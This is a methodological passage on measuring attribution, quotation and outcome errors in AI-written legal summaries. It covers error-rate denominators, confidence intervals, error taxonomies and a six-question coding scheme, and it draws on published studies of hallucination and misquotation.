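Even with an agreed definition of an error, the error rate depends on whether one counts statements or whole summaries. Suppose 3% of a summarizer's statements are wrong and errors occur independently. The chance that a 20-statement summary has no errors is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so about 46% of such summaries contain at least one error. For five-statement summaries, the figure is about 14%.

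The same summarizer could get 3% of its statements wrong and have an error in 46% of its summaries. Readers can compare a study that reports errors per statement with one that reports errors per summary only if they know how long the summaries were and how the errors were spread among them.

Both units can also mislead when used alone. The error rate per summary rises when a tool writes more, even if each sentence is just as reliable, and padding lowers the rate per statement. For example, a five-statement summary that misattributes one claim has an error rate of 20%. Adding 15 correct statements about the date, the court and the lawyers' names lowers the rate to 5%, although the reader is just as badly misled. The best remedy is to ask every tool for the same length and publish both rates, along with the average number of statements per summary.

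To get both rates, raters should judge each statement, and the researcher can then work out which summaries contain an error. Asking raters for a single verdict on the whole summary is quicker but less reliable. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, re-examined four collections of summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models judge every sentence, then compared the human verdicts with two ways of combining the sentence scores, one applying this strict rule and the other taking an average.

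The human verdicts matched the average better for all five judging models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. People seem to have passed summaries that were mostly right. Zhang and colleagues also had a person review 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had marked as faithful, and 61 were unsupported. A verdict on a whole summary can therefore hide a bad sentence, and a misattribution is often a single bad sentence among many good ones. The check was small and covered only the most suspicious cases, so it doesn't show how often people miss errors.

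### The right denominator for misattribution

An error rate also needs a suitable denominator. Many statements in a summary are not attributed to anyone ("The trial lasted nine days"), so they cannot be misattributed. If eight of a summary's 20 statements name a speaker and one of those eight names the wrong speaker, the error rate is 5% of all statements but 12.5% of attributed statements. The second figure is more useful because readers want to know how often the tool's attributions are wrong.

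Similarly, the EBU study counted quotation errors only among answers that contained quotations. Of 1,053 such answers, 128 (12%) had a significant problem. Dividing by all 2,709 answers would have given 5%.

But if the error rate covers only attributed statements, a summarizer can improve its score by dropping attributions, because statements that name no source are not counted. An allegation restated as fact, such as "The agency knowingly concealed the audit," would not count as an error, although a study of misattribution should catch it.

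The researcher therefore needs a second denominator, which has to come from the source document. For each statement in the summary, a rater finds the supporting passage in the document and notes whose claim it is. The statement needs a credit if the document presents it as the claim or view of a particular person or body, but not if it is, for example, an undisputed filing date. The rater then records whether the summary credits the right speaker, the wrong one or nobody.

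These invented results for two summarizers show what happens without the second count. Each wrote 400 statements, of which 120 needed a credit.

| | Summarizer A | Summarizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right speaker | 102 | 38 |
| Wrong speaker | 12 | 2 |
| No speaker | 6 | 80 |
| Wrong speaker, as a share of attributed statements | 11% | 5% |
| No speaker, as a share of statements needing a credit | 5% | 67% |
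| Either fault, as a share of statements needing a credit | 15% | 68% |

On attributed statements alone, B looks twice as good as A. In fact B presents two-thirds of other people's claims as plain fact.

Raters need a rule for credits that cover several sentences. If a summary begins a paragraph with "According to the complaint" and continues with two more allegations, most readers will understand that the complaint is still the source, so marking the later sentences as uncredited would be too strict. But if a sentence about the court's ruling comes in between, readers may no longer be sure of the source, and the next allegation needs a new credit. The rule should also cover the opposite error, in which a summary presents a court's finding as a party's claim. If the court found that the agency concealed nothing, writing "The agency says it concealed nothing" would understate the judgment.

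Neither denominator includes claims that the summary left out entirely, such as a dissent. To measure those omissions, the researcher has to count how many of the essential points listed before the test are missing from the summary.

### How uncertain a small sample is

Hagar and colleagues found unsupported statements in 12 of 40 responses (30%) about the TikTok dispute. Another 40 responses from the same tools would probably have given a somewhat different rate. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

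The textbook method takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts a margin. It works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a study finds no errors in 20 summaries, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, as though the tool could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on simulated data and found that its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*. For *x* errors in *n* summaries, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

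(*x* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* √(*np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4) / (*n* + *z*²)

Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the center of this range is roughly the error rate after adding four imaginary results to the sample, two errors and two correct results. This pulls extreme error rates toward 50%. For 12 errors in 40, the center is 13.92/43.84, or 31.8%, and the margin is 13.7 percentage points, so the interval is about 18% to 45%.

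The fault was common in those tests, but the interval is too wide to tell whether it affected a fifth or two-fifths of the responses. The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. All 40 responses concerned one political dispute, so the results for patent judgments, for example, could fall well outside it.

Anglin points out that if 300 of 2,000 texts contain the thing a researcher wants to detect, the uncertainty about how often a program detects it depends on those 300. Similarly, a study of 800 statements may include only 60 that report a dissenting judge's views, and the precision of its estimate of how often summaries credit dissents correctly will depend on those 60.

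### When errors cluster

Statements from the same summary are usually not independent. If a summarizer mistakes the dissent for the majority opinion, it will probably misattribute every sentence it draws from the dissent. Suppose a study checks 40 summaries of 20 statements each and finds 24 wrong statements out of 800, or 3%. If the errors fell at random, they would affect about 18 summaries. If they came in groups of four, they would affect only six summaries, or 15% of the sample, though the rate per statement would still be 3%.

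If all 800 statements were independent, the Wilson interval would be about 2.0% to 4.4%. With the errors in groups of four, the uncertainty would be greater, because the 24 errors amount to six separate mistakes and one more or one fewer would change the total by four.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for this situation. A standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth. In this example we would expect 0.6 errors per summary, so the six bad summaries each have 3.4 more than expected and the other 34 each have 0.6 fewer. We square these differences, add them up, take the square root and divide by 800:

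√(6 × 3.4² + 34 × 0.6²) / 800 = 1.1 percentage points

The ordinary formula gives 0.6 points. The 800 statements therefore contain about as much information as 228 independent ones, and a Wilson interval based on 228 statements runs from about 1.4% to 6.1%.

Gaps at least this large occur in real tests. On DROP, a test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tested how models play strategic games, reports that intervals were typically about four times wider once the researchers allowed for repeated trials under the same conditions.

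The correction is imperfect. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors were also unreliable in small samples, and Anglin's simulations show that an effective sample size needs a further adjustment when there are few groups. A study with 40 summaries should therefore give most weight to its rate per summary, which does not depend on how errors cluster within summaries. This approach works only if every summary comes from a different document. If four tools or four runs summarized the same judgment, the researcher has to treat the judgment as the cluster.

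When comparing tools, it is still a good idea to use the same documents for all of them. Some judgments are hard for all summarizers, and taking the difference between two tools' scores on each document cancels out much of that shared difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the comparison by a third.

### How many summaries to check for rare errors

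The worst errors may be rare. Suppose a tool turns an acquittal into a conviction in 1% of its summaries. A sample of 40 summaries would have a 67% chance of containing no such error (0.99^40). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a researcher would need to check about 300 summaries.

The true error rate may be above zero even when a sample contains no errors. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting errors in model output, reports the opposite result, failure in all 180 attempts, with a Wilson interval of 97.9% to 100%. By the same formula, the upper limit on the true rate is about 2% if a study finds no errors in 180 summaries, and nearly 9% if it finds none in 40. A study would need about 380 summaries with no errors to bring the upper limit below 1%. It would need about 750 summaries to measure a rate of 2% to within one percentage point.

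Few teams can pay experts to check that many. They can save effort by sampling only documents where the error is possible, since a tool can't turn an acquittal into a conviction in a contract dispute. If one judgment in 20 contains an acquittal, a random sample of 400 would include only about 20 useful cases. A sample of 300 judgments that all contain acquittals would be smaller and far more informative. The error rate it gives would apply only to such judgments, so the researcher would have to divide it by 20 to estimate the rate across all the court's judgments.

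## Classifying errors of attribution and context

Raters have to record what kind of error each statement contains, using types the researcher defined in advance. An error rate alone doesn't show whether a summarizer invents things, mixes up speakers or leaves out who won, and these errors need different remedies. For example, a link from each sentence to its source passage might expose a wrong speaker, but it wouldn't supply a missing verdict.

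Researchers have published many lists of error types, mostly for news stories, conversations or chatbot answers. When a rater applies one of these lists to a summary of a court judgment, the most important errors often share a category with unrelated ones or fit no category.

### What existing lists catch and miss

The newspaper checklists had no entry for a wrong speaker or for an allegation reported as a finding. General lists of AI errors have a similar gap. One widely used list comes from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), in which raters sorted the errors in 2,250 machine-written news summaries into seven types. Three concern the parts of a sentence: the relation (a regulator "rejected" a vaccine that it had approved), the entity (the wrong vaccine) and circumstances such as place, time or degree of certainty.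 The other four cover unclear pronouns, wrong links between sentences, content from outside the article and grammar too broken to understand. Raters put only about 1% of errors under "other". The summarizers in that study are now obsolete, but *Where did you get that?* (2025) still uses an adapted version of the list to check summaries against the passages they cite.

The small "other" group shows that raters could classify nearly every error, but it doesn't show that the categories were informative. If a summary says "The court said the agency 'knowingly concealed' the audit" when the words came from the complaint, a rater would probably call this an entity error, because the subject of the sentence is wrong. That would put it in the same category as naming the wrong vaccine. If the summary drops the attribution and says "The agency knowingly concealed the audit", the error is harder to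 classify. It might be a circumstance error, since that category covers degree of certainty, but the category also covers wrong dates. A summary that left out the court's decision would be counted as having no error, because the list has no type for omissions.

Error lists made for conversations fit better because conversations have several speakers. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) studied summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, and its error types include "stating opinion as fact". In one interview, a travel expert said that airlines had forfeited their right to operate without government intervention, and a summary reported the forfeiture as fact. Another type covers changes of tense or certainty. One summary said that a judge "has allowed" thousands of students who had not passed to potentially graduate, although it was only possible that the ruling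 would allow this. The list has no separate type for naming the wrong speaker, which falls under "mis-referencing" along with mistakes such as confusing a current fleet with its planned replacement.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two faults. "Speaker misattribution" means that the summary swaps or confuses speakers, and "viewpoint distortion" means that it presents something a speaker said as fact. Ramnath and colleagues found viewpoint distortion in 20.8% of 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. The model often left out who had said something, even though each conversation had only two speakers, both clearly labeled. They consider this fault subjective and acceptable when little is at stake, which may be right for a chat about recipes, but in a summary of a lawsuit it can present an accusation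 as fact.

Error lists for legal AI mostly cover other problems. The inaccuracy types in *TriBench-Ko* are hallucination, omission and misapplication of statutes. *Parthenon Law* (2026) sorts AI agents' failures on legal tasks into ten classes, including missing facts, wrong dates and misused rules, but has none for attributing a statement to the wrong speaker. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, does include misattributed jurisdiction as an error type. In one answer, the tool cited a British Columbia decision but attributed it to the Yukon courts.

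Another approach is to check whether a summary covers each part of a judgment. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), a law expert scored summaries of Indian judgments on how well they covered the parties' arguments, the court's reasoning and the "ruling by the present court". This helps find omissions, but a summary that presented the plaintiff's argument as the ruling might still score well for covering the argument, because the score doesn't measure whether the summary keeps the parts distinct.

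Coverage lists also depend on someone noticing what a summary of each type of document needs to include. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the kinds of fact that a good summary should contain for six kinds of text. It lists counterarguments for news and interviews but not for government reports, where it lists governance, evaluations, recommendations, regulation and finances. By that list, a summary of an inspector's report could omit the agency's rebuttal and still count as complete.

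### The BBC/EBU Toolkit

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, which the BBC and the EBU published in October 2025 as a companion to their study of news answers, has the most detailed list of failures for such answers. It lists 38 types, illustrated with answers from the study. Four concern direct quotations, many others concern links and sources, and several of the rest suit legal documents.

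One type of error is misleading or incorrect attribution of opinion. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" believed that Viktor Orbán's reforms had undermined Hungary's democratic institutions, but the Swedish broadcaster SVT held no such opinion. A summarizer makes the same mistake when it credits a court with an argument that the court only recited. A related error is failing to label opinion clearly. When asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot repeated the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it.

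Another type of error is wrong scope. Czech law neither permits nor prohibits surrogacy, but Perplexity described this lack of regulation as a complete ban. Missing detail can be equally misleading. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, but left out the source's explanation that only 29 had enough data to judge, so the proportion was 25 out of 29. The list also includes missing viewpoints, as when Copilot used an article about a radio debate and reported only one side.

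These categories are more useful for legal summaries than the general lists, but raters would have trouble using them to count errors. An unattributed opinion fits both the type for unlabeled opinion and the type for incorrect attribution, whose definition includes missing attribution. Two raters could therefore classify the same error differently. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* states that its types overlap, which does little harm in newsroom training, one of its purposes.

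The division between opinion and fact is a bigger problem. An allegation that an agency hid an audit is a factual claim that nobody has yet proved. A holding binds lower courts, so it is more than someone's opinion, but it is not a factual claim of that kind either. A rater who can only choose between "opinion" and "fact" cannot record that a summary turned an allegation into a finding.

### The study of TikTok documents

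Hagar and colleagues faced the same shortage of suitable categories in the study that identified attribution drift. They used 300 documents on the TikTok ban (145 legal documents, 150 news articles and five academic papers) and put five requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM. The broadest request was for the dominant arguments for a ban. Another was for a summary of the five most comprehensive documents, and a third was for the national security arguments in the court cases. The two narrowest concerned the Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. One was for a comparison with a *Washington Post* article, and the other was for the arguments point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers.

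The researchers repeated the requests with collections of 10, 100 and 300 documents. They drew the smaller collections at random but always included the decision and the *Post* article. ChatGPT accepted only 100 documents per project, so they could not test it on the largest collection. Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination, the study's term for any unsupported statement. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. When asked to compare the decision with the article, ChatGPT and Gemini made errors with every size of collection they were tested on.

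The paper gives inconsistent counts for two of the tools. Its methods section says that ChatGPT gave 10 answers and the others 15 each, but its results section lists 10 for Gemini and 15 for ChatGPT. The methods section is almost certainly right, because five requests for each of two collections make 10 answers for ChatGPT. The published error counts also fit this reading. The paper reports an average of 4 hallucinations per faulty answer for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, and the 5 hallucinations it rated "alarming" were 14% of the total, which implies a total of about 36. If Gemini gave six faulty answers, NotebookLM two and ChatGPT four, the total is 6 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 1.5 = 36. With the Gemini and ChatGPT numbers swapped, it would be 31. The mix-up doesn't change the rates of faulty answers, because 6 of 15 and 4 of 10 are both 40%.

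The difference between the tools is less certain. NotebookLM gave 2 faulty answers out of 15 (95% Wilson interval about 4% to 38%), and Gemini gave 6 out of 15 (about 20% to 64%). The researchers call their findings directional, but 15 answers per tool are too few to support their conclusion that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt.

The study is more valuable for the kinds of error it found. The researchers classified errors using the six types in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023): wrong numbers, wrongly expanded acronyms, invented people, invented quotations, wrong places, and merged events from different times. Several of the TikTok errors were invented quotations, and one was a wrongly expanded acronym. The researchers labelled almost all the rest "miscellaneous".

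The list fitted badly because it came from a different task. Rawte and colleagues gave models tweets from the *New York Times* and headlines that fact-checkers had examined, then studied what the models wrote in response. The models had no collection of documents whose speakers they could confuse, so the researchers had little reason to create a type for lost attribution.

Hagar and colleagues reread the miscellaneous errors and found two main patterns. One was attribution drift. In the other, a tool described a document in ways its text didn't support, such as by saying that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was "intended for legal practitioners". They suggest adding an error type for each pattern. They don't report how many errors fit each one. One person did all the coding, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have sorted the errors the same way.

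### Six questions for each statement

A scheme for legal summaries can borrow from all these lists, but it needs to separate speaker, legal status and outcome. It also needs clear boundaries between categories, or raters will disagree about the category even when they agree that a sentence is wrong. In the following version, a rater answers six questions in order.

1. *Content.* Does the document contain this material, whoever said it?
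2. *Speaker.* Does the summary credit the right person or body, and does it give a credit wherever the reader needs one?
3. *Legal status.* Does it present allegations as allegations, findings as findings and dissents as dissents?
4. *Stage and outcome.* Does it correctly report how far the case had got and what the court did?
5. *Limits.* Does it keep the conditions, scope and hedges that belong to the claim?
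6. *Omission.* Does the summary leave out anything that would reverse the reader's impression?

Before opening the summary, the rater should read the document and write down the speakers, the stage of the case and the outcome. Otherwise a fluent summary may influence how the rater reads the document. The stage is especially important because what looks like a finding in a ruling on a request to dismiss may only be an assumption.

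The rater checks content first because a statement that nobody in the document made has no correct speaker. The rater marks such a statement as unsupported and moves on. The claim that a court filing was "intended for legal practitioners" would fail this check if nothing in the filing supported it.

Raters should read the content question narrowly. Suppose a summary says a court upheld a law that it actually struck down. The document doesn't contain that claim, but it does contain the law and a ruling on it, and the summary misstates only the outcome. The rater should set aside the speaker, status, outcome and limits, and ask whether the document contains the rest of the claim. Without this rule, raters would classify most errors as content errors and would seldom need the remaining questions.

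For the speaker question, the rater should record wrong credits and missing credits separately, because the two denominators for misattribution require both counts. Attribution drift counts as a missing credit and usually also fails on legal status, since a claim without a speaker reads as an established fact.

Limits and omission can be hard to tell apart. A limit qualifies the claim itself, as in "may", "only in criminal cases" or "on this record". An omission concerns a separate fact, such as the court's rejection of the claim in a later paragraph. The rater answers the omission question last, after reading the whole summary, because a later sentence may supply a fact missing from an earlier one.

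The threshold for counting an omission as an error is deliberately high. When Ramnath and colleagues counted any missing detail as an error, 73% of their summaries failed. They point out that the alternative of asking whether a summary has all the "necessary" details is vague, because people need different things. Deciding whether an omission reverses the reader's impression still takes judgment, but the question is much narrower. The researcher scores lesser omissions separately, against a list of essential points written before the test. For example, leaving out the dissent from a judgment that cleared an agency would count as a missing point on that list, but it wouldn't reverse the impression that the agency won.

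It also helps to ask raters about omissions in a separate question. When Tang and colleagues asked only whether each sentence was consistent with the document, some raters marked accurate sentences as inconsistent because the summary was incomplete.

### The questions applied to the audit case

In the invented audit case, the court finds no evidence for the complaint's allegation of concealment, but Judge Reyes, in dissent, considers two of the agency's emails evidence of it.

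The table shows how a rater would code eight possible summary sentences. For the first seven, suppose that the summary says elsewhere that the agency won, so nothing important is missing. The last sentence is a complete summary.

| Sentence | Fails on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint alleges that the agency destroyed an audit. | Content | Nobody mentions destruction. |
| The agency's own inspectors allege that it "knowingly concealed" an audit. | Speaker | The allegation comes from the complaint, and nothing shows that inspectors filed it. |
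| The complaint shows that the agency "knowingly concealed" an audit. | Legal status | "Shows" treats an allegation as proved. |
| The court dismissed the complaint at the outset. | Stage and outcome | The court considered the evidence and entered judgment. |
| The court found no evidence that the agency had ever concealed an audit. | Limits | The case concerned one audit. |
| Judge Reyes ruled that two emails proved officials had hidden the audit on purpose. | Legal status and limits | A dissenting judge doesn't rule for the court, and "reads as evidence" has become "proved". |
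| The court found that the agency did not conceal the audit. | Limits (borderline) | The court found no evidence of concealment, which is a weaker statement. |
| The complaint alleges that the agency "knowingly concealed" an audit, and one judge read two of its emails as evidence that officials hid it on purpose. | Omission | Every word is accurate, but a reader would think that the agency lost or was about to lose. |

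The borderline sentence could reasonably pass or fail. The agency won, and most readers would take the two versions to mean the same thing, but a plaintiff can be unable to prove something that happened. If a whistleblower later produced the missing evidence, "The court found no evidence of concealment" would still describe the judgment accurately, and it would be unfair to say that the court had declared the agency innocent.

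The researcher should settle this choice in the written rules before rating starts. The stricter answer is safer because it keeps to the court's own words. The rater can also flag the sentence as borderline, so that the researcher can publish the error rate with and without such cases.

### When a statement fails more than one question

A statement can fail several questions at once. "The court said the agency 'knowingly concealed' the audit" has the wrong speaker and the wrong legal status, although the summarizer may have made only one slip. The rater marks every question that the statement fails, but stops if it fails on content. A statement counts once in the overall error rate, however many marks it has, but every mark counts in the breakdown by type, so the types will add up to more than the number of faulty statements.

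*Parthenon Law* uses the opposite rule. A program searches the explanation of each failure for keywords in a fixed order, starting with numbers and dates, and assigns the failure to the first class that matches. If an agent both missed a deadline and misused a legal rule, and the explanation mentioned both, the failure would count only as a date error. This rule counts each failure once and is practical for sorting about 15,000 failures automatically, but the order of the classes affects which errors look common. In a study of legal summaries, a first-match rule would hide many cases where a summary presents an allegation as a finding. Those statements often get both the speaker and the legal status wrong, and they would count only as speaker errors because the speaker question comes first.

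Real errors are often mixed in this way. When Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools in spring 2024, Westlaw's tool attributed the trial court's holding in *Chizmar v. Mackie* to the Alaska Supreme Court. The trial court had opposed damages for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis without physical injury, and the Supreme Court had reversed that holding. The answer names the wrong speaker and omits the reversal, so it also gets the outcome wrong.

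Another of the tool's answers shows why raters need a separate question about the outcome. According to the answer, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had held that using interest on clients' pooled trust accounts for charity was automatically a "taking" of property under the Constitution. A panel of the court's judges had held this, but a larger group of its judges then overruled the panel. The court's name is correct, so a rater who checked only the speaker might pass the answer.

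The limits question would catch a mistake by another product in the same test, Ask Practical Law AI. According to its answer, a rule admitting a dying person's statements as evidence could theoretically apply to any case that met the rule's conditions, but the rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases.

Double coding can lead readers to mistake one problem for two. Naming the wrong speaker often makes the status wrong too, so the two counts will tend to rise together. Researchers can reduce the confusion by also publishing the most common combinations of errors.

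### Naming the wrong overruled case

Errors about what a court did can be hard to spot when every name in the summary appears in the document. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested this with 236 pairs of U.S. Supreme Court cases in which one decision had explicitly overruled another. Five models received the full text of the later case, including any concurrences and dissents, and were asked which case or cases it had overruled. The median text was about 17,600 words.

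An answer counted as correct only if it named every overruled case. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73% correctly, GPT-5 71%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 33%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 scored below 3%. These were preview or release versions from mid-2025 that newer models have since replaced, so the scores are now less useful than the kinds of mistakes the models made.

In *Garland v. Washington* (1914), the Court overruled *Crain v. United States*. One model answer gave *Rogers v. Peck* as the overruled case, which the opinion mentions but does not overrule. Under the six questions, that answer passes on content, because the case is in the document, but fails on outcome. Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, a 1925 case that appears nowhere in the opinion, so its answer fails on content. Searching the opinion for the case name would catch only Flash-Lite's mistake.

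A third answer was incomplete because the model named only *South Carolina v. Gathers* as overruled by *Payne v. Tennessee*, which also overruled *Booth v. Maryland*. A summary that left out *Booth* would be marked down on the list of essential points, but it would fail on omission only if its wording suggested that *Booth* was still good law. The researchers don't report how often each kind of mistake occurred.

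They also asked the models to confirm the true relationship, that the later case had overruled the earlier one. GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and wrongly said no 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 42% of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. When asked the reverse, whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models scored 100%. The researchers argue that the models could reject the reversed version from the dates alone, without understanding the opinion.

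The test had no pairs in which a later opinion merely cited or distinguished an earlier case, so the correct answer was always "true" in one set and always "false" in the other. Neither set measures how often a model would wrongly accept that the Court had overruled *Rogers v. Peck*. A study of summaries could measure this by including opinions that discuss many precedents and overrule only one, or none.

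GPT-5 may also have remembered some of the answers instead of finding them in the opinion. It named the right cases for 82% of pairs from 1954 onward but only 35% of those from 1810 to 1881, a group of just 17 pairs. The researchers attribute the drop to old-fashioned legal language and to training data that favors modern texts. But lawyers and textbooks also discuss modern overrulings far more often, which could make those answers easier to remember.

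## Checking quotations

Readers expect quotation marks to enclose someone's exact words. *Quote … Unquote* (2006), a paper on quotation in arguments, cites several researchers who think that a direct quotation also suggests what the speaker intended. An AI summary can quote the words exactly and still misrepresent the intention, so an evaluator has to check both.

Suppose a judge writes, "The agency's account would be convincing if the emails did not exist," and a summary reports that the judge called the account "convincing". The judge did use that word, but rejected the account.

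Checking a quotation takes three separate tests:

- *Wording.* Does the source document contain the quoted words exactly as the summary gives them?
- *Speaker.* Did the person or body named in the summary say or write them?
- *Meaning.* Does the quotation mean in the summary what it meant in the source document?

The "convincing" quotation fails only on meaning. In the invented audit case, "The court said the agency 'knowingly concealed' the audit" quotes the phrase accurately but attributes it to the wrong speaker and misrepresents its meaning, because the phrase came from a complaint that the court rejected.

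A program can do most of the wording test, because it only has to compare two pieces of text. It can also suggest a speaker by finding the nearest name, though a person should confirm it. But a program can't settle the meaning test, because the answer depends on what a reader would understand. The words that change that understanding could be an "if" in the same sentence, a rejection two paragraphs later or a heading ten pages earlier. Researchers can use a language model to assess meaning, but they would still have to check its output against human judgment.

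### Matching a quotation to the document

The program first lists everything in quotation marks in the summary, along with the speaker named there. A person then removes titles, nicknames and other phrases that don't report anyone's words. The remaining quotations go through six steps.

1. *Normalize the text.* Give both texts the same style of quotation marks, dashes and spacing. Rejoin words split by line breaks, and remove page headers and footnote numbers that interrupt sentences. Keep an untouched copy of each text in case a difference turns out to matter.
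2. *Search for an exact match.* Record every place where the words occur, because a judge may quote a phrase from the complaint and a dissenting judge may repeat it.
3. *Search for a near match.* If the exact search fails, compare the quotation with every passage of similar length. Count how many words one would have to add, delete or replace to make the two identical. The researcher might treat a passage as a near match if this number is at most a fifth of the quotation's length. A rater should look for the remaining quotations by hand before calling them fabricated.
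4. *Treat brackets and ellipses.* Split the quotation at each ellipsis and check that the parts occur in the same order in one speaker's words. Let a bracketed word match whatever it replaced. A rater then reads the missing words to see whether they mattered.
5. *Locate the speaker.* Work back from the match to the nearest words that show whose statement it is. Record the whole chain if a judge is quoting a complaint that quotes an email.
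6. *Read a fixed window before and after.* The rater might read the paragraph containing the match and the paragraphs on either side. With no fixed length, raters may stop early when a quotation looks fine and keep searching when they suspect a fault.

Very short quotations are hard to match to a single passage. The word "convincing" might occur 30 times in a long judgment, and the program can't tell which occurrence the summarizer used. A fair rule is to pass the quotation if any occurrence has the speaker and meaning that the summary gives it.

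The window can also be too short. Judges often attribute a long account only once, so raters should read back to the last attribution even if it lies outside the window. The court's final decision may be 40 pages away, which is another reason for raters to write down the outcome before they open the summary.

### Quotation errors in answers about news

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes four ways in which AI assistants get quotations wrong, including fabricating and altering them. A fabricated quotation does not appear in the source. For example, when asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, Gemini quoted a description of him as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", which was not in the source it cited. An altered quotation only partly matches the source. ChatGPT wrote that Justin Trudeau had called American tariffs a "stupid trade war", but his words were "It's a very stupid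 thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the Canadian journalist who checked the answer thought the mistake probably came from those reports.

The third failure is attributing a quotation to the wrong person or describing the speaker misleadingly. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although its cited source correctly attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of the American vice president, JD Vance.

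Finally, an assistant may copy someone's words without marking them as a quotation, as Perplexity did in an answer about why Zelensky doesn't wear suits. A program that looks for quotation marks will miss this, so it also needs to search the summary's unquoted text for long runs of words, perhaps eight or more, that also appear in the document. Many of these matches will be harmless in a legal summary, because repeating a statute's wording is often the safest way to report it.

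None of the four types covers an exact quotation, credited to the right person, whose meaning has changed. The EBU study had the same gap in its question about quotations, which asked journalists to check the words and the speaker. Its results, from answers that the assistants gave in May and June 2025, were:

| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant problem | Lesser problem |
|---|---|---|---|
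| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 103 (36%) |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 65 (25%) |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 80 (26%) |
| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 43 (23%) |
| All four | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 291 (28%) |

About 40% of the answers with quotations had some problem with the quotations. The 95% Wilson intervals for the rate of significant problems are about 16% to 25% for Gemini and 2% to 8% for Copilot, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study counted answers rather than individual quotations, and an answer with more quotations has more chances to include a faulty one.

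The BBC's earlier study, published in February 2025, tested the same four assistants in December 2024, including ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotations the assistants took from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article cited. The 13% is a share of quotations, not of the study's 362 answers, so its denominator differs from that of the EBU's 12%. It also covers any alteration, while the EBU's figure covers only serious problems. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show whether the assistants had improved.

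### Misquotations in legal briefs

Judges have found fabricated quotations in documents filed with their courts. In *An v. Archblock*, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) examined a motion that attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to an earlier case, *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*. The judge couldn't find the sentence in *Deutsch*, which was about a request for an arrest warrant, or in any other case.

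*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI models could catch errors of this kind. Most of the test material was 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts. For misquotations, they had a model replace one or two words with synonyms, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". For misrepresentations, they changed what the brief said a case had decided.

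The models could search the web and a free database of court opinions. The table shows the share of planted errors that four of them found.

| Model | Misquotations found | Misrepresentations found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 72% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64% | 49% |

All four did better on wording than on meaning. GPT-5 found the most errors but also raised many false alarms. Across all error types, only 41% of the passages it flagged contained errors, compared with 76% for Claude Code.

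The models had to find the right opinion before they could check a quotation, and about a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. An evaluator of summaries already has the source document, so an ordinary text search would catch nearly all synonym swaps with very little computation. There is little reason to use a language model to check the wording.

Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms turned out to be mistakes in the original briefs. Liu and colleagues list 17 of these, mostly misspelled names and wrong volume or page numbers. Five involve quotations, such as "jurisdiction over all" where the court had written "jurisdiction of all". In another of the five, "so abstract and sweeping" became "so theoretical and broad". This change looks so much like a planted error that it would be worth checking against the brief as filed.

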